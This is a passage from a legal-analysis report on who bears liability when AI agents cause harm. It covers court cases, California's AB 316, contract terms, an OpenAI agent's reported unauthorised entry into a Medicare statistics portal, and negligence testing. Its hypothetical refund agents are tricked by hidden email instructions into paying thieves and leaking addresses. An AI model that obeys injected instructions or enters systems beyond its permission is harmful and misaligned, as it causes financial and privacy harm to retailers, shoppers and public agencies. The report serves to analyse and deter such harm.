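These rulings decided which claims could go ahead, not whether Workday's software discriminates. A higher court could still reject the theory that Workday is an agent. FMG Law thinks courts may be reluctant to accept that technology providers are shielded from liability, which is a reasonable reading of the case so far but only a law firm's opinion.

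The theory would fit the hiring agent from the EU example well, because its builder supplies a product that ranks applicants and decides whom to invite. Mobley's argument depends on how discrimination laws define an employer, so a shopper suing the refund agent's builder over a leaked address would need a different argument, probably negligence.

Mobley's case also shows how bias tests could matter in court. A disparate-impact claim does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, so how often the software rejects different groups is central. The 2024 ruling sent the case to discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. If a vendor has tested its product with thousands of invented CVs, as Asenion did with Savos, the applicants' lawyers can ask for the results.

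### California's ban on blaming the AI

California law would probably now forbid Air Canada's main argument. AB 316, enacted in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The three verbs are broad enough to cover the model developer, the agent builder and the retailer.

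AB 316 does not make any of them automatically liable. Under existing law, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Legislature, 2025), and the claimant still has to prove a case under that rule or another one. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clearer.

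Suppose a shopper in California sues the retailer because the refund agent gave her address to a former partner. The retailer cannot argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. It can argue that the former partner already had the address, that the builder had removed a privacy check in an update, or that nobody could have foreseen the trick that persuaded the agent. If a tester had described the same trick in a report two months earlier, the retailer would struggle to make the last argument.

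The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The wording supports that description, but courts will have to decide how narrow the ban is. A defendant who may not argue that the AI acted by itself may still want to argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, which is a similar claim. A sensible court would ask for evidence of what the company knew and tested. It would not accept the general unpredictability of language models as an excuse, because then a company could make the forbidden argument in different words.

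### How contracts divide a wrong payment

Contracts decide how the companies share a loss among themselves, mainly through three kinds of term. A warranty is a promise about the product. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims, usually from outsiders. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. The terms and figures below are invented but follow familiar patterns in business software contracts.

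| Term | Between model developer and builder | Between builder and retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service works broadly as documented, with no promise that the model's outputs are correct | The payment tool rejects refunds above the retailer's limit, with no promise about the agent's other decisions |
| Indemnity | The developer covers copyright claims, and the builder covers claims about its own product | The builder covers copyright claims, and the retailer covers claims about how it uses the agent |
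| Liability cap | The last 12 months' fees, or $600,000 | The last 12 months' fees, or $24,000 |
| Testing | The builder must check that the model suits its product | The retailer must test the agent with its own data before launch |
| Changes | The developer gives 30 days' notice of a new model | The builder may update the agent without notice |

One Friday evening, the builder releases an update that accidentally switches off the payment tool's limit. A thief discovers this and persuades the agent to pay 100 refunds of $400 before the retailer's staff return on Monday. The retailer loses $40,000, recovers $4,000 from a bank, and spends $9,000 finding out what happened, for a net loss of $45,000.

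The builder has broken its warranty, so the retailer has a good claim. But the cap limits it to $24,000, and the retailer bears the other $21,000. The builder might try to pass its share to the model developer, because the model agreed to refunds it should have refused. But the developer never promised that the model would refuse them, so the builder recovers nothing.

Now suppose the limit works, but the thief hides instructions in emails and gets 500 refunds of $80. The loss is still $45,000. This time the payment tool has done what the builder promised, and the builder made no promise about how the agent would treat hostile emails. The retailer bears the whole loss unless it can show that the builder broke some other duty.

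Even a good claim may be worth little after legal costs. If the retailer has a chance q of winning, a loss L, a cap C and legal costs K that it cannot recover, suing is worth on average

q × min(L, C) − K.

With a 60% chance of winning and $10,000 in costs, the retailer's claim over the broken limit is worth 0.6 × $24,000 − $10,000, or $4,400. If the thief had caused a loss of $450,000, the claim would still be worth $4,400, because the cap would be the same.

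Caps therefore leave most of a large loss with the deployer, which can usually see the least of how the agent works. The builder still has some reason to be careful, because a fault that hit 200 customers at once could cost it up to $4.8 million. Under the contract, the model developer risks losing much less in such a case.

The parties could also argue over the testing clause. If the retailer never tested the agent, the builder may claim that the retailer contributed to its own loss. A retailer that tested the agent in the spring and received an unannounced update in the autumn has a good answer to that claim, provided it kept the results and a record of which version it tested.

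A retailer with some bargaining power should ask for notice of updates, access to the tool logs and a higher liability cap for payments that break its limits. It should also ask for the warranty on the payment tool, because a builder can honestly promise that a limit enforced by ordinary software will hold. A small retailer may have to accept the builder's standard terms, but it can still set a daily limit of $2,000 in its own payment system. With that limit, the thief would have taken only about $6,000 over the weekend.

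If the shopper whose address leaked sues the builder, the retailer may have to reimburse the builder under the indemnity in the example. The shopper did not sign that contract, so its cap does not limit what she can claim. The retailer might rely on its own terms of sale to limit her claim, but consumer law restricts such terms, and the Air Canada case shows that a company must at least submit them as evidence.

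### A victim with no contract: the Medicare portal

Some victims have no dealings with any company in the chain. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia.

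The agent was an internal one that no customer was using, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI had therefore developed the model, built the agent and was the only organisation running it. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

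The news took about three months to reach the people who needed it. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and Services Australia does not notice |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia receives security tips from the public |
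| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| By 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The last date and the notice to the signals directorate come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. OpenAI caused most of the delay because it took two months to find the incident and another four weeks to report it. But Services Australia also took eleven days to contact OpenAI after seeing the email.

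OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it should warn people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, so many other victims may have depended on the company that harmed them to tell them.

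Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. It could try a claim in negligence, but courts in countries with English-style law are cautious about compensating purely financial losses, such as the cost of a week-long staff investigation. It would also have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. In June OpenAI might have argued that it could not foresee such a break-in, but that argument became much weaker for every developer once the Hugging Face incident was public in July.

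OpenAI will not face criminal penalties either, according to a Guardian report repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Several Australian experts had wanted a prosecution, but crimes of unauthorised access generally depend on intent, and OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted all of them, but it has not released the review. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. Another is to explore a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company that is responsible for developing a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to show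 that anyone intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to use ignorance of the danger as a defence.

The government also wants a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that neglect security, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people to do this and how it would check that they were competent.

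These measures are still proposals, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the planned laws. As described, the new offence covers companies that develop models. It would apparently not cover a retailer that connected somebody else's model to a badly protected payment tool, and it might not cover the firm that built the agent. A fine or conviction would not by itself reimburse Services Australia. The published recommendations on reporting and criminal law would help victims find out about a breach, but they would still need a civil claim or a settlement to recover money.

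### What a stress-test report does in a dispute

In a negligence case, a stress-test report can help the retailer show that it took reasonable care, or help the shopper show that the retailer launched the agent despite knowing about a fault. Neither the Air Canada decision nor the Workday rulings dealt with a stress test of an agent, so what follows applies general negligence law rather than summarizing decided cases about AI.

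American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the resulting loss. Judges and juries seldom calculate this precisely, but a test report can supply the number that is usually missing.

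In an invented example, a tester finds that a shop's refund agent reveals another customer's address in one of every 200 conversations of a certain kind. The shop has 2,000 such conversations a year, so it can expect about ten leaks. If each does $1,500 of harm on average, the expected harm is $15,000 a year. A privacy check would cost $4,000. If the shop read the report and skipped the check to save money, it would have great difficulty defending that decision in court.

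Not testing is usually a bad idea, even though some companies may think it safer, because the law of negligence also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. A retailer that gave an agent its customers' addresses without first testing it against any attacks would have to explain why, when free testing tools were available. Testing would also let the retailer fix faults before they cause a leak, which is the best way to avoid a lawsuit.

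A retailer should assume that the other side in a lawsuit may see its test report. Parties to American lawsuits can demand relevant documents. Confidential communications with lawyers have some protection, but hiring the tester through a law firm does not guarantee secrecy. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a large data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. The same reasoning could apply to a routine test before launch, which has an even more obvious business purpose.

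Under American evidence rules, a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been careless, so fear of seeming to admit fault is not a good reason for the retailer to leave the agent unfixed. The rule does not protect a report that the retailer received before the accident. A company's knowledge of a fault can also begin with a single complaint, as Air Canada's correspondence with Moffatt shows. In February 2023 an employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. If it had misled another customer the following month, that email would have been strong evidence that Air Canada knew about the problem.

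The retailer therefore needs a record of what it did about each finding. For a serious fault, the record should show the repair and a successful retest on the version that customers will use. The retailer can reasonably accept some smaller faults, such as an agent that occasionally passes a simple refund request to an employee, if a named manager writes down why. An old report with 12 open, unanswered findings would probably hurt the retailer more than a harsher report whose findings it had dealt with.
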